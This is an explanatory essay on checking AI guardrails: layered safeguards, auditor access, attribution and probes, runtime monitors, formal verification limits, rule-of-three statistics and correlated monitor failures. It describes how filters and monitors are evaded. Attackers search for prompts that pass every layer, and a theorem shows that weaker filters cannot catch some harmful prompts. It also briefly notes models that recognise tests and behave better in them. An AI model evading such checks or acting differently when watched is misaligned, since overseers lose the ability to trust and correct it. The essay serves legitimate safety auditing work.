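# Explainable AI and runtime monitoring for verifying guardrails in frontier models

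## Guardrails, opaque models and the meaning of verification

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, when connected to a browser or a terminal, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of what they can do is dangerous, so their developers add guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop a model from producing or doing something prohibited, such as explaining how to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.

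Developers tell the public and governments that these guardrails work. Two kinds of tools might help others check this claim. Explanation methods are techniques for finding out why a model gave an output or what it represents internally. Runtime monitors are programs, models or people that check a system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal state during use or soon after. How much either can establish depends on what a model is, how much of it the checker can see, and what "the guardrails work" means.

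### Why a frontier model is opaque

If a bank's software refuses transfers above a limit, an auditor can find the line of code that contains the limit, but a frontier model has no such line for its refusals. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training algorithm rather than chosen by a person. The algorithm runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. When a user sends a request, the computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called activations. If the model declines to help with a weapon, the refusal is a result of this arithmetic, and nobody can point to the part that contains the rule.

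The developer can print out every weight and activation but cannot look up what they mean. Secrecy further limits most outsiders to the text they send and the text that comes back. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a guardrail that would have changed its model's answers on an estimated 0.03% of traffic without telling users, who would have had no good way to tell such an answer from an ordinary bad one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Anthropic dropped the policy after protests from researchers.

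### One request through five layers

Developers stack guardrails so that if a request gets past one, another may still stop it. For cyber abuse, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection and disruption of threats after the fact. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands and browse the web) to break into a hospital's records system.

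Trained refusal is the innermost layer. The developer has trained the model to decline harmful requests, and it will usually decline this one. But the training produces a tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and some requests will not trigger it. Suppose this request doesn't, and the agent starts to comply.

Input and output classifiers come next. These are separate programs that sort text into permitted and prohibited. Anthropic's are versions of its Claude models that the company has prompted or further trained for the job, and several can run on the same conversation, each looking for one kind of harm. If one of them flags the hospital request, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or block the answer. (An input classifier may act before the model has written a word. The order here runs outward from the model and does not follow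 the clock.)

If the classifiers miss the request too, limits on tools and permissions may still stop it. An agent in an isolated environment with no route to the hospital's network cannot break into it, even if the model complies with the request. These limits don't depend on anyone judging the request correctly. OpenAI's plan for Astra included tighter isolation and access controls, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), and Anthropic built an option to disable its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. However, an agent without network access is also less useful to the hospital's own IT staff.

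Account enforcement acts on users rather than individual requests. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then reviews each account's summaries together, which can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. The hospital's attacker might get a warning or lose the account, possibly after the attack. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts in 2026 after researchers had used its models for biological work that could have aided weapons development.

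The outermost layer is the contract. Usage policies and terms of service prohibit the attack and give the company grounds for closing the account, but they do not stop the attack by themselves.

### Levels of access

An outside auditor needs more access than a subscription provides to check these layers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe how much an auditor can see, and adds a category for information about the system's development and use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what an auditor can examine at each level of access, including the classifiers.

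| Access | What the evaluator sees of the model | What the evaluator sees of the guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs, sometimes the model's written reasoning | The combined effect of all layers; in generous versions, a switch to turn classifiers off |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as certain activations or the probabilities of possible next words | The classifiers' responses to each input and output |
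| White-box | All weights and activations, with freedom to retrain the model | The classifiers themselves, which the evaluator can test apart from the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation | Deployment details and the developer's own test results |

Casper and colleagues object that black-box testers cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. When the hospital request fails, the tester therefore does not know which layer stopped it. The classifier switch lets the tester find out by running the request with the classifier on and then off. Without the switch, a strong classifier can hide the fact that the model itself refuses almost nothing, and the tester would discover this only when the classifier failed.

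*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the actual system, and describes the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That description is too strong for frontier models, which can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. But black-box access still has an advantage over documents and source code, which may describe a different system from the one customers use.

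*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that third-party access was often black-box only and remained at the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to build new ones.

### Explanation methods

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. One simple method is to remove a word, run the model again and measure the change. If removing "hospital" turns a refusal into an answer, the word contributed to the refusal, but the score does not show why.

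A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active "features". Researchers look at the texts that switch a feature on and try to label it, for example as "computer intrusion". The label is a guess and can be wrong or too narrow.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether the current request concerns a cyberattack. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether to refuse.

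The simplest method is to use the model's own explanation, either by asking for its reasons or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. This needs only black-box access, although the chain of thought is available only if the developer shows it. The explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect what caused the output, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text and nothing in that process guarantees that it is true.

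Research on explaining AI predates frontier models. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to organise the field with its explainable AI programme. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Early AI systems worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps. The neural networks that replaced them performed better but offered no such trace. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency wanted systems that could explain their rationale to users, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. Its teams tried modifying neural networks to learn more explainable features, building models with a more readable structure, and experimenting on finished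 models from outside to infer simpler approximations of them.

The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to follow up a machine's recommendation. DARPA therefore judged explanations by whether users were satisfied with them, predicted the system's behavior better, did their task better and trusted the system to the right degree. Verifying a guardrail sets a stricter requirement, because an explanation that satisfies an inspector but is wrong about the cause of a refusal is worse than no explanation.

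### Runtime monitors

A text classifier flags prohibited content in a model's inputs or outputs. It is a guardrail when it blocks that content and a monitor when it only records it. It works without information about the model's internals.

An activation monitor is a probe that runs on live traffic. In Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Together they add only about 1% to the compute used, which makes it practical to screen every exchange.

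A developer can have another model read an agent's transcript, which records its reasoning, commands and results. This catches problems that no single message reveals, such as a long series of harmless-looking steps towards a hospital's database. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers both reasoning and actions. Campus Technology reports that the monitoring can pause or end an agent's work, and that it sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

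Human reviewers usually come last because they are slow and expensive. They can recognise new kinds of misuse and judge context better than a classifier can. But they mostly see what an automated monitor has flagged, so they are unlikely to see anything it misses.

All of these monitors depend on having something legible to inspect. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four sources: internal activations, chain of thought, external actions and messages between AI systems. The institute's full study, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

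Checking a program while it runs is an idea from software engineering, where it is called runtime verification. The field grew out of a workshop in 2001. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with model checking, which considers all possible executions of a system and quickly becomes unmanageable for large ones. Runtime verification examines a single execution, so it gives precise information about that run but none about runs that have not happened. A monitor may react passively, by recording a violation, or actively, by intervening, and it may have to return "don't know" until it has observed more of the run.

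Engineers generate such a monitor from an exact specification, for example "the program never writes to a file after closing it". Nobody has written an equally exact specification of "helps with a cyberattack", so developers of AI monitors use examples and written policies instead. The resulting monitors make mistakes at some rate, even when their code runs perfectly.

### Three things "the guardrails work" can mean

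Verifying a guardrail can mean showing that the guardrail now running is the one that was tested, that it acts when it should, or that the harm it targets does not occur. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be false while another is true.

Even a good test of a guardrail does not show whether it is running in deployment. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises the company's risk report, about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since said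 that it is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Customers cannot easily check even which model they are getting. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably detects a provider that secretly substitutes another model and is determined to hide it. Honest providers also make detection harder, because they change system prompts, settings and numerical formats for good reasons. *CertClaim* (2026) showed that existing audits either wrongly flag some of these providers or miss modified versions of the promised model. It proposes that a provider's claim should include every configuration the provider is authorised to use.

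Special hardware offers a stronger check. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the provider and the auditor load the model and the tests into a sealed area of a processor, which issues a signed record containing digital fingerprints of the weights and code. Users can later receive a similar record with the model's answers, tying those answers to the audited model. The provider must agree to this, and the record covers only what is inside the sealed area. It would have exposed Anthropic's stray setting only if the classifiers and their configuration had been inside too.

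Whether a guardrail acts when it should is a matter of rates. The miss rate is the share of prohibited cases that a monitor fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted cases that it wrongly flags. Coverage is the share of a system's activity that it examines at all. If prohibited activity is spread evenly, and the miss rate is measured on the cases the monitor examines, then

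share of prohibited activity flagged = coverage × (1 − miss rate).

A monitor that examines 90% of activity with a 5% miss rate flags 85.5% of prohibited activity (0.90 × 0.95), assuming prohibited activity is spread evenly. If prohibited activity is concentrated in the unexamined 10%, the monitor flags less of it, and possibly none, even though the published miss rate stays the same.

Miss rates can be calculated for refusals in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's cyber tests and complied with the other 8.5%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% is the miss rate for trained refusal on that set of requests. It is weak evidence about other requests or the full stack of layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the general point that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across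 settings".

False positives are hard to count. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut by about 85% the cases in which a biology question sent the user to a less capable model. That is a large improvement, but calculating a false-positive rate would also require knowing how many permitted questions users asked. Counts of mistaken account bans are also incomplete. Anthropic recorded about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, but these figures leave out wrongly banned users who never appealed.

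Whether the harm occurs depends on many factors that no guardrail controls. An attacker refused by one model can try another. In an innocent example from Fortune, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted help responding to a hack and used an open-source Chinese model after Anthropic's models refused. A guardrail can also fail without harm following, because the person asking was curious, incompetent or a tester. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, so some guardrail failures are to be expected.

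Anthropic's eleven-month gap may have been a failure that caused no harm. After finding it, the company ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and another 30 from the testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. For the rest of the 133 million exchanges, confidence that there was no such misuse depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses it.

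## What logic and statistics allow a test to prove

A single run of an AI system can be enough to show that a guardrail has failed, as when an agent deletes a customer's database without permission. Other failures appear only when someone compares many runs, and even a complete record of every run would not show whether the developer has kept some promises. These limits come from logic and arithmetic, so a better monitor does not remove them.

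### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists call the sequence of states or actions in one run a trace, and they treat a property as a set of traces, namely all those that comply. *Defining Safety and Liveness* (2020) gives the usual informal division: a safety property means that a bad thing never happens, and a liveness property means that a good thing eventually happens. "The agent never sends an email without approval" is a safety property. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. ("Safety" is a technical term here. A safety property can be about something harmless, such as the order of entries in a log.)

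A trace that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair the violation. No finite record can violate a liveness property, because the required event may still happen. For example, a complaint that has waited three years might be answered tomorrow. A 30-day deadline for answering turns the requirement into a safety property, because a record that reaches day 31 without an answer shows a violation. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines liveness and shows that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a trace satisfies the original property exactly when it satisfies both.

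Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, later showed that a monitor that watches one run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. Roughly, the monitor has to halt every run that would break the policy and let the others continue. When it halts a run, it has seen only a finite beginning. If that beginning could still have grown into a compliant run, halting was a mistake. So every run that breaks the policy must have a beginning that no continuation can make compliant, which is what defines a safety property. Basin and colleagues (2012) restate this as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run. Their example is history-based access control, where what a program may do next depends on what it has already done.

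The converse does not hold, because a rule can be a safety property and still be unenforceable, for instance if the monitor sees the action too late to stop it. A monitor with more powers, such as holding back a single action or inserting a missing one, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

The rule "No tool call without approval" meets every condition. A small program sits between the agent and its tools, keeps a list of approvals, and blocks any call not on the list. The program works equally well whether the model is confused, manipulated or hostile. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for AI agents, describes monitors that check rules written in temporal logic and add only milliseconds per rule. Turning ordinary-language policies into such rules remains an open problem, according to the survey. The guarantee is also narrow, because a tired employee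 who approves everything still satisfies the rule.

The rule "no instructions for biological weapons" has the right form for a monitor to enforce, because the appearance of such text is a definite event. But nobody has an exact definition of such instructions, so the monitor actually enforces "no text that the classifier scores above the threshold". The miss rate measures how far this falls short of the intended rule.

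"No mass surveillance" is much harder to turn into a rule that a monitor can enforce. A request to summarise one person's public posts is ordinary, but fifty thousand such requests from two hundred accounts could be a surveillance programme, even if each session looks harmless. If a provider treats all of its traffic as one long run, "no customer profiles more than 100 people a month" becomes an enforceable safety property. But this rule limits the number of profiles regardless of their purpose, so it would block a historian who exceeds the limit and miss a ministry that splits the work among several providers. A search for a missing person and a search for a dissident can produce identical traces, and then no monitor that sees only traces can permit one and block the other.

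*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a class of requirements that apply to a system's whole set of traces rather than to each trace separately. One example is secure information flow, which requires that an outsider learn nothing about a secret. To test this, a checker has to compare runs that differ only in the secret and see whether the outsider could tell them apart. Another example is a service level agreement, such as a promised average response time, which one slow response does not break.

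Two common claims about frontier models are hyperproperties, meaning that they describe sets of runs rather than single runs. The claim that a model refuses the same requests in tests and in use is about pairs of runs, and each run may look fine alone even when the pair violates the claim. Because model outputs are partly random, a tester has to compare refusal rates, not just two runs. The claim that the miss rate is below 5% is about a whole population of runs, so a single miss does not refute it.

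| Guardrail | What decides whether it holds | Enforceable by halting one run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool call without approval | The actions so far | Yes |
| No weapons instructions in the output | The text so far and a judgement about its meaning | Only as the classifier draws the line |
| Every flagged account eventually gets a human review | The whole future of the account | No, unless the rule has a deadline |
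| The same refusals in tests and in use | Many runs compared | No |
| No mass surveillance | Many sessions, possibly several providers, and the user's purpose | No |

### How far formal proof has scaled

Ideally, we could prove that a guardrail's learned classifier gives the right answer on every input. Formal verification of neural networks attempts this with claims of the form "for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) has the property ψ". The region is usually a small neighbourhood of one example, such as all images that differ from a given photo by a tiny amount in each pixel, and the property is that the classification stays the same. A test covers only the inputs someone tried, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

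Most verifiers pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how these ranges become too wide. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. The result is twice the first input, so it also lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that treats the sum and the difference as unrelated gets a range from −4 to 4. This range contains every possible output, so the verifier will never prove something false with it. However, it is twice as wide as necessary, and the excess width grows with each layer.

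If the range becomes too wide to settle the question, an incomplete verifier returns "unknown". A complete verifier splits the region into pieces and checks each one, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Better versions of the technique track how the numbers depend on each other, but need a lot of memory. For one network with a single very wide layer, Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory use from about 27 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor by dividing the work between two.

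An annual competition shows what the best verification tools can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the largest network had 138 million weights and classified images. Language models are transformers, an architecture that is harder to verify. The competition's transformer benchmark used image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 weights, which its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. The competition's only benchmark on the safety of text used classifiers with about 4,000 weights. In that benchmark, a language model turns a sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks that a small classifier still recognises the sentence, for example as a medical query, anywhere in a box around the numbers for its rewordings. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model.

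The winning tool in the competition solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, but the problems were chosen to be feasible for such tools. An open-weight language model with 70 billion weights is about 500 times the size of the largest network in the competition. Even on image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the same tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

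AI is now speeding up this work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build the second-place verifier in two months. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that language models make mistakes but can keep writing proofs without tiring, and that a conventional program can check their output, so a mistake only wastes time. Its author adds that people must now review specifications more carefully than ever, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. Making proofs easier to produce does not solve this problem for guardrails, which still lack an exact specification.

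Text causes a further problem because a sentence has no obvious small neighbourhood. One alternative is to cover all inputs up to some length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier without access to the model's internals may then have to try them all in the worst case. With the 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-2 uses, there are about 10^47 inputs of length ten. Another is to work with the numbers that represent the text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model from 2019. For 40% of the samples, it certified that the predicted next token stays the same within a very small neighbourhood. A less cautious setting gave 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong.

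Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied formal verification to guardrail classifiers by checking only the last step. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the final activations, and drew boxes around them. The classifier's last step is a weighted sum of these activations, so its lowest score anywhere in a box is

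lowest score = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where wᵢ is the weight on activation i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the two ends of the box in that direction, and b is a constant. If even this score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. It was below the threshold in every configuration they tried, so every classifier had a hole.

I would not read too much into those holes, one might say in a seminar, and there are good reasons for caution.

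A box contains a lot of empty space, and a point inside it may not correspond to any text that a person could write. Kezins and colleagues could not turn their counterexamples back into prompts. When they described the toxic region as a probability distribution instead, the classifier would flag 90% of it for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error.

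*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists the guarantees available for full-size language models. They cover a wrapper around the model, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a trace of actions, but not what the model itself computes in the worst case.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

If nobody can prove what a model will do, an inspector might settle for an explanation of what it did. Suppose a model refuses the request about the hospital's records, and an attribution method gives the word "hospital" a high score. The inspector would like to conclude that the model would have answered if the request hadn't contained that word.

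Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that such conclusions can be worthless for methods that are complete and linear, a popular class that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

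The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Call the chance of correctly detecting the second hypothesis the hit rate, and the chance of wrongly announcing it the false-alarm rate, each taken in the worst case over all models that fit. Then

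hit rate ≤ false-alarm rate.

The scores are no better than a coin toss for determining how a model behaves near an input, because models with opposite behaviour there can receive identical scores. This happens because the scores also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the input.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, with some of the baseline falling outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions, which is true of neural networks of ordinary size. The first assumption is less natural for language, because a word is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof extends to discrete features that take more than a few values, which excludes features with only two values,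 such as whether a word is present.

The worst case may not be typical, since training might produce only models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of several standard datasets and comparing the scores with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The networks were small, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

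*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also reaches an impossibility result, but for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It finds that scoring groups of features together avoids the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly. For the hospital request, that means running the simple word-removal test several times. This answers the question about that word in that request, and no theorem rules it out.

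### Filters weaker than the model

A developer could also surround the model with filters instead of trying to understand it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this approach fails for some possible models. Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter, which reads each request and either rejects it or passes it on. The filter's designers can query the model freely while they train the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights when in use. The filter must run significantly faster than the model, and it must let through ordinary prompts, which vary widely. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are encrypted messages that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation. Under these assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can tell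 from ordinary ones.

Most of these assumptions are realistic. Developers want filters that use much less compute than the model, and ordinary prompts are certainly varied. No one has proven that time-lock puzzles exist, as is true of most assumptions in cryptography, but cryptographers have had a plausible candidate since 1996 and have recently found others.

The theorem's weak point is that it proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That precedent is a reason to distrust any claim that a filter works for all models, but it is not evidence that any model in use resembles the one in the proof. Two further theorems cover all filters that run in polynomial time, which includes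 practically any filter a company could run, but they assume that the model actively cooperates with attackers.

A filter on outputs has more information, since it receives both the request and the answer. Ball and colleagues show that it can still fail, even if it runs for longer than the model. This result depends on the assumption that the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, which is false for a leaked password but more plausible for their example of a long business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain clients.

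They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This follows from the theorems if it means that filters cannot guarantee safety for arbitrary models, but filters may still stop most attacks on the models people actually use. The theorems also do not apply directly to probes, which read the model's activations, though this is not evidence that probes work.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports that as filters made more queries per prompt, from one to sixteen, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero for every model. But the filters scored text with simple word-based rules, so the plateau may reflect crude filters more than a general limit.

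### Rare failures and the rule of three

Without a proof, the remaining option is to test the guardrail many times and count failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester tries n requests drawn independently from the same population. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

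n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

By the statistical rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but no stronger claim. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

In Anthropic's review of its contractor chats, staff read and cleared 92 transcripts, most of which a model had picked out as high risk. That selection made the search more useful, but it means the rule gives no bound. If the 92 had been a random sample, the upper bound would have been 3/92, or 3.3%, which is over 4 million of the 133 million exchanges.

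Running three million trials is feasible for a text classifier, but judging the results is harder. People would need 250,000 hours to read 3 million answers at five minutes each, so another model usually does it. If that model misses a share m of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials rises from 3/n to 3/(n × (1 − m)). A judge that misses half the failures therefore doubles the number of trials needed. More trials will not reveal a kind of failure that the judge always misses.

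Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. In a 1993 paper on life-critical software, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates such as one per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the software.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by calculating the chance that a system with no failures so far will keep running without one. If nothing else is known about the failure rate, and all values are equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for a time t without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for a further time s without failing. When s = t, the chance is one half. So a guardrail that has just passed 3 million trials has an even chance of handling the next 3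 million requests without failing, which is three days of use at a million requests a day. Claiming better odds requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

Testers can also miss rare failures because the model's answers vary randomly. If a model gives a prohibited answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries the prompt 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If users send the prompt a million times, they will get about 100 such answers.

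*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this kind of sampling with calculation. It reads the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token and builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished branch. A fixed checker classifies each finished answer as acceptable or unacceptable. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the unacceptable ones 0.02, the other 0.08 is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable answer is certainly between 0.90 and 0.98.

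Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, looking for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. Their method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also gives formal bounds on the probability of harmful outputs. This is progress because it yields proofs about large models. But each of Wadhwa and colleagues' proofs covers only one prompt, so they have to sample prompts to draw conclusions about a wider population. Every result also depends on the checker's accuracy.

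Attackers undermine the rule of three more seriously than any of this. The rule assumes that requests in use come from the same population as the tests, but an attacker searches for a request that gets past the guardrail rather than drawing one at random. Once he has found it, he can send it a thousand times or publish it. A failure rate of one in a million on ordinary traffic doesn't measure how long the search takes, and after it succeeds, the failure rate for this attacker may be close to 100%.

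The trials can also depend on each other. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 different attacks and has a program produce 1,000 variations of each, for 3 million trials. If all the variations of an attack succeed or fail together, there are only 3,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is 0.1% instead of one in a million. Even that bound applies only to the kinds of attack the tester thought of. If the model also recognises tests and behaves better in them, the clean results don't describe its behaviour in real use.

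### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day, of which 10 are prohibited. A monitor examines all of them, with a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These rates are illustrative, and experiments on probes and content classifiers have measured real ones. Each day the monitor produces

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

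Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are true, even though the monitor correctly classifies about 99.9% of permitted requests. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, review takes about 84 hours a day, or full-time work for ten or eleven people who almost never find anything. They may well become careless, which would give the whole process a higher miss rate than the monitor alone.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the review to about 9 hours a day. Raising the monitor's threshold would achieve this, but it usually causes more misses. Alternatively, a second, more careful classifier could check the alarms before people see them. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of the true ones, reviewers again need about 9 hours a day, and the combined miss rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

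The rarity of prohibited requests also makes the miss rate hard to measure in use. The monitor misses an average of half a prohibited request per day, and reviewers could find these only by reading requests that raised no alarm. Reading 10,000 of those a day, chosen at random, would take over 800 hours a day and uncover a missed request about once every 200 days. In practice, developers estimate miss rates by planting prohibited requests of their own, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those resemble real ones.

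### When two monitors fail together

Adding a second monitor that can also raise the alarm should reduce misses. The chance that both miss a prohibited request is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If two monitors each miss 5% of prohibited requests and their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, the share is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is ten times as much. With 10 prohibited requests a day, one gets past both monitors every 40 days on average in the first case and every 4 days in the second.

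Testing each monitor alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the second monitor's overall miss rate can be 5% in both. The test has to run both monitors on the same prohibited requests and count the ones both miss. By the rule of three, supporting a joint miss rate of at most 0.25% takes about 1,200 prohibited requests with no joint misses. The second monitor also adds false alarms. If its errors on permitted requests are independent of the first's, the daily total roughly doubles to 2,000, and reviewing them takes about 167 hours a day.

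Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption in aircraft software, where engineers sometimes run several separately written versions of a program, hoping they won't fail together. They argued that no feasible experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. AI monitors have more reasons to fail together than those programs did. Two classifiers may be versions of the same model, share training examples and apply the same written policy, so if one misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the other probably will too. An attacker who can try requests against the whole system will also keep searching until one gets past both.

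Layers that work in different ways, such as a classifier and a limit on network access, are less likely to fail together, but one careless configuration change could still switch off both. Developers who multiply miss rates in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) therefore need evidence about joint failures as well as a test of each layer.

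## Experiments that test explanations against known answers

If auditors study an ordinary AI model's internals and report that it has no hidden tendency to help certain users break the rules, there is no known answer to check their report against. Researchers therefore train a known property into a model, give the model to people or programs without disclosing the property, and count how often an explanation method leads them to it. Unlike the worst-case theorem about attribution scores, these experiments measure how often a method fails on particular models.

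### Maps of networks that had learned nothing

The easiest way to set up a known answer is to use a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test these maps, a popular kind of attribution that highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. They took trained networks, replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as more layers are randomized.

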